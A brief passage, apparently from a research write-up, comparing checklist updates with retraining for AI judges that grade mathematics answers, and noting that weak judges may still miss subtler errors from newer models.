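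Updating guidance is easier than retraining a judge. Each training set for the mathematics judges contained 70,000 comparisons, whereas a strong model can rewrite a checklist in one call after reading a few recent responses. But a new checklist cannot make a weak judge read more closely, so if newer models' errors are harder to see, the judge may miss more of them even with a list of what to look for.
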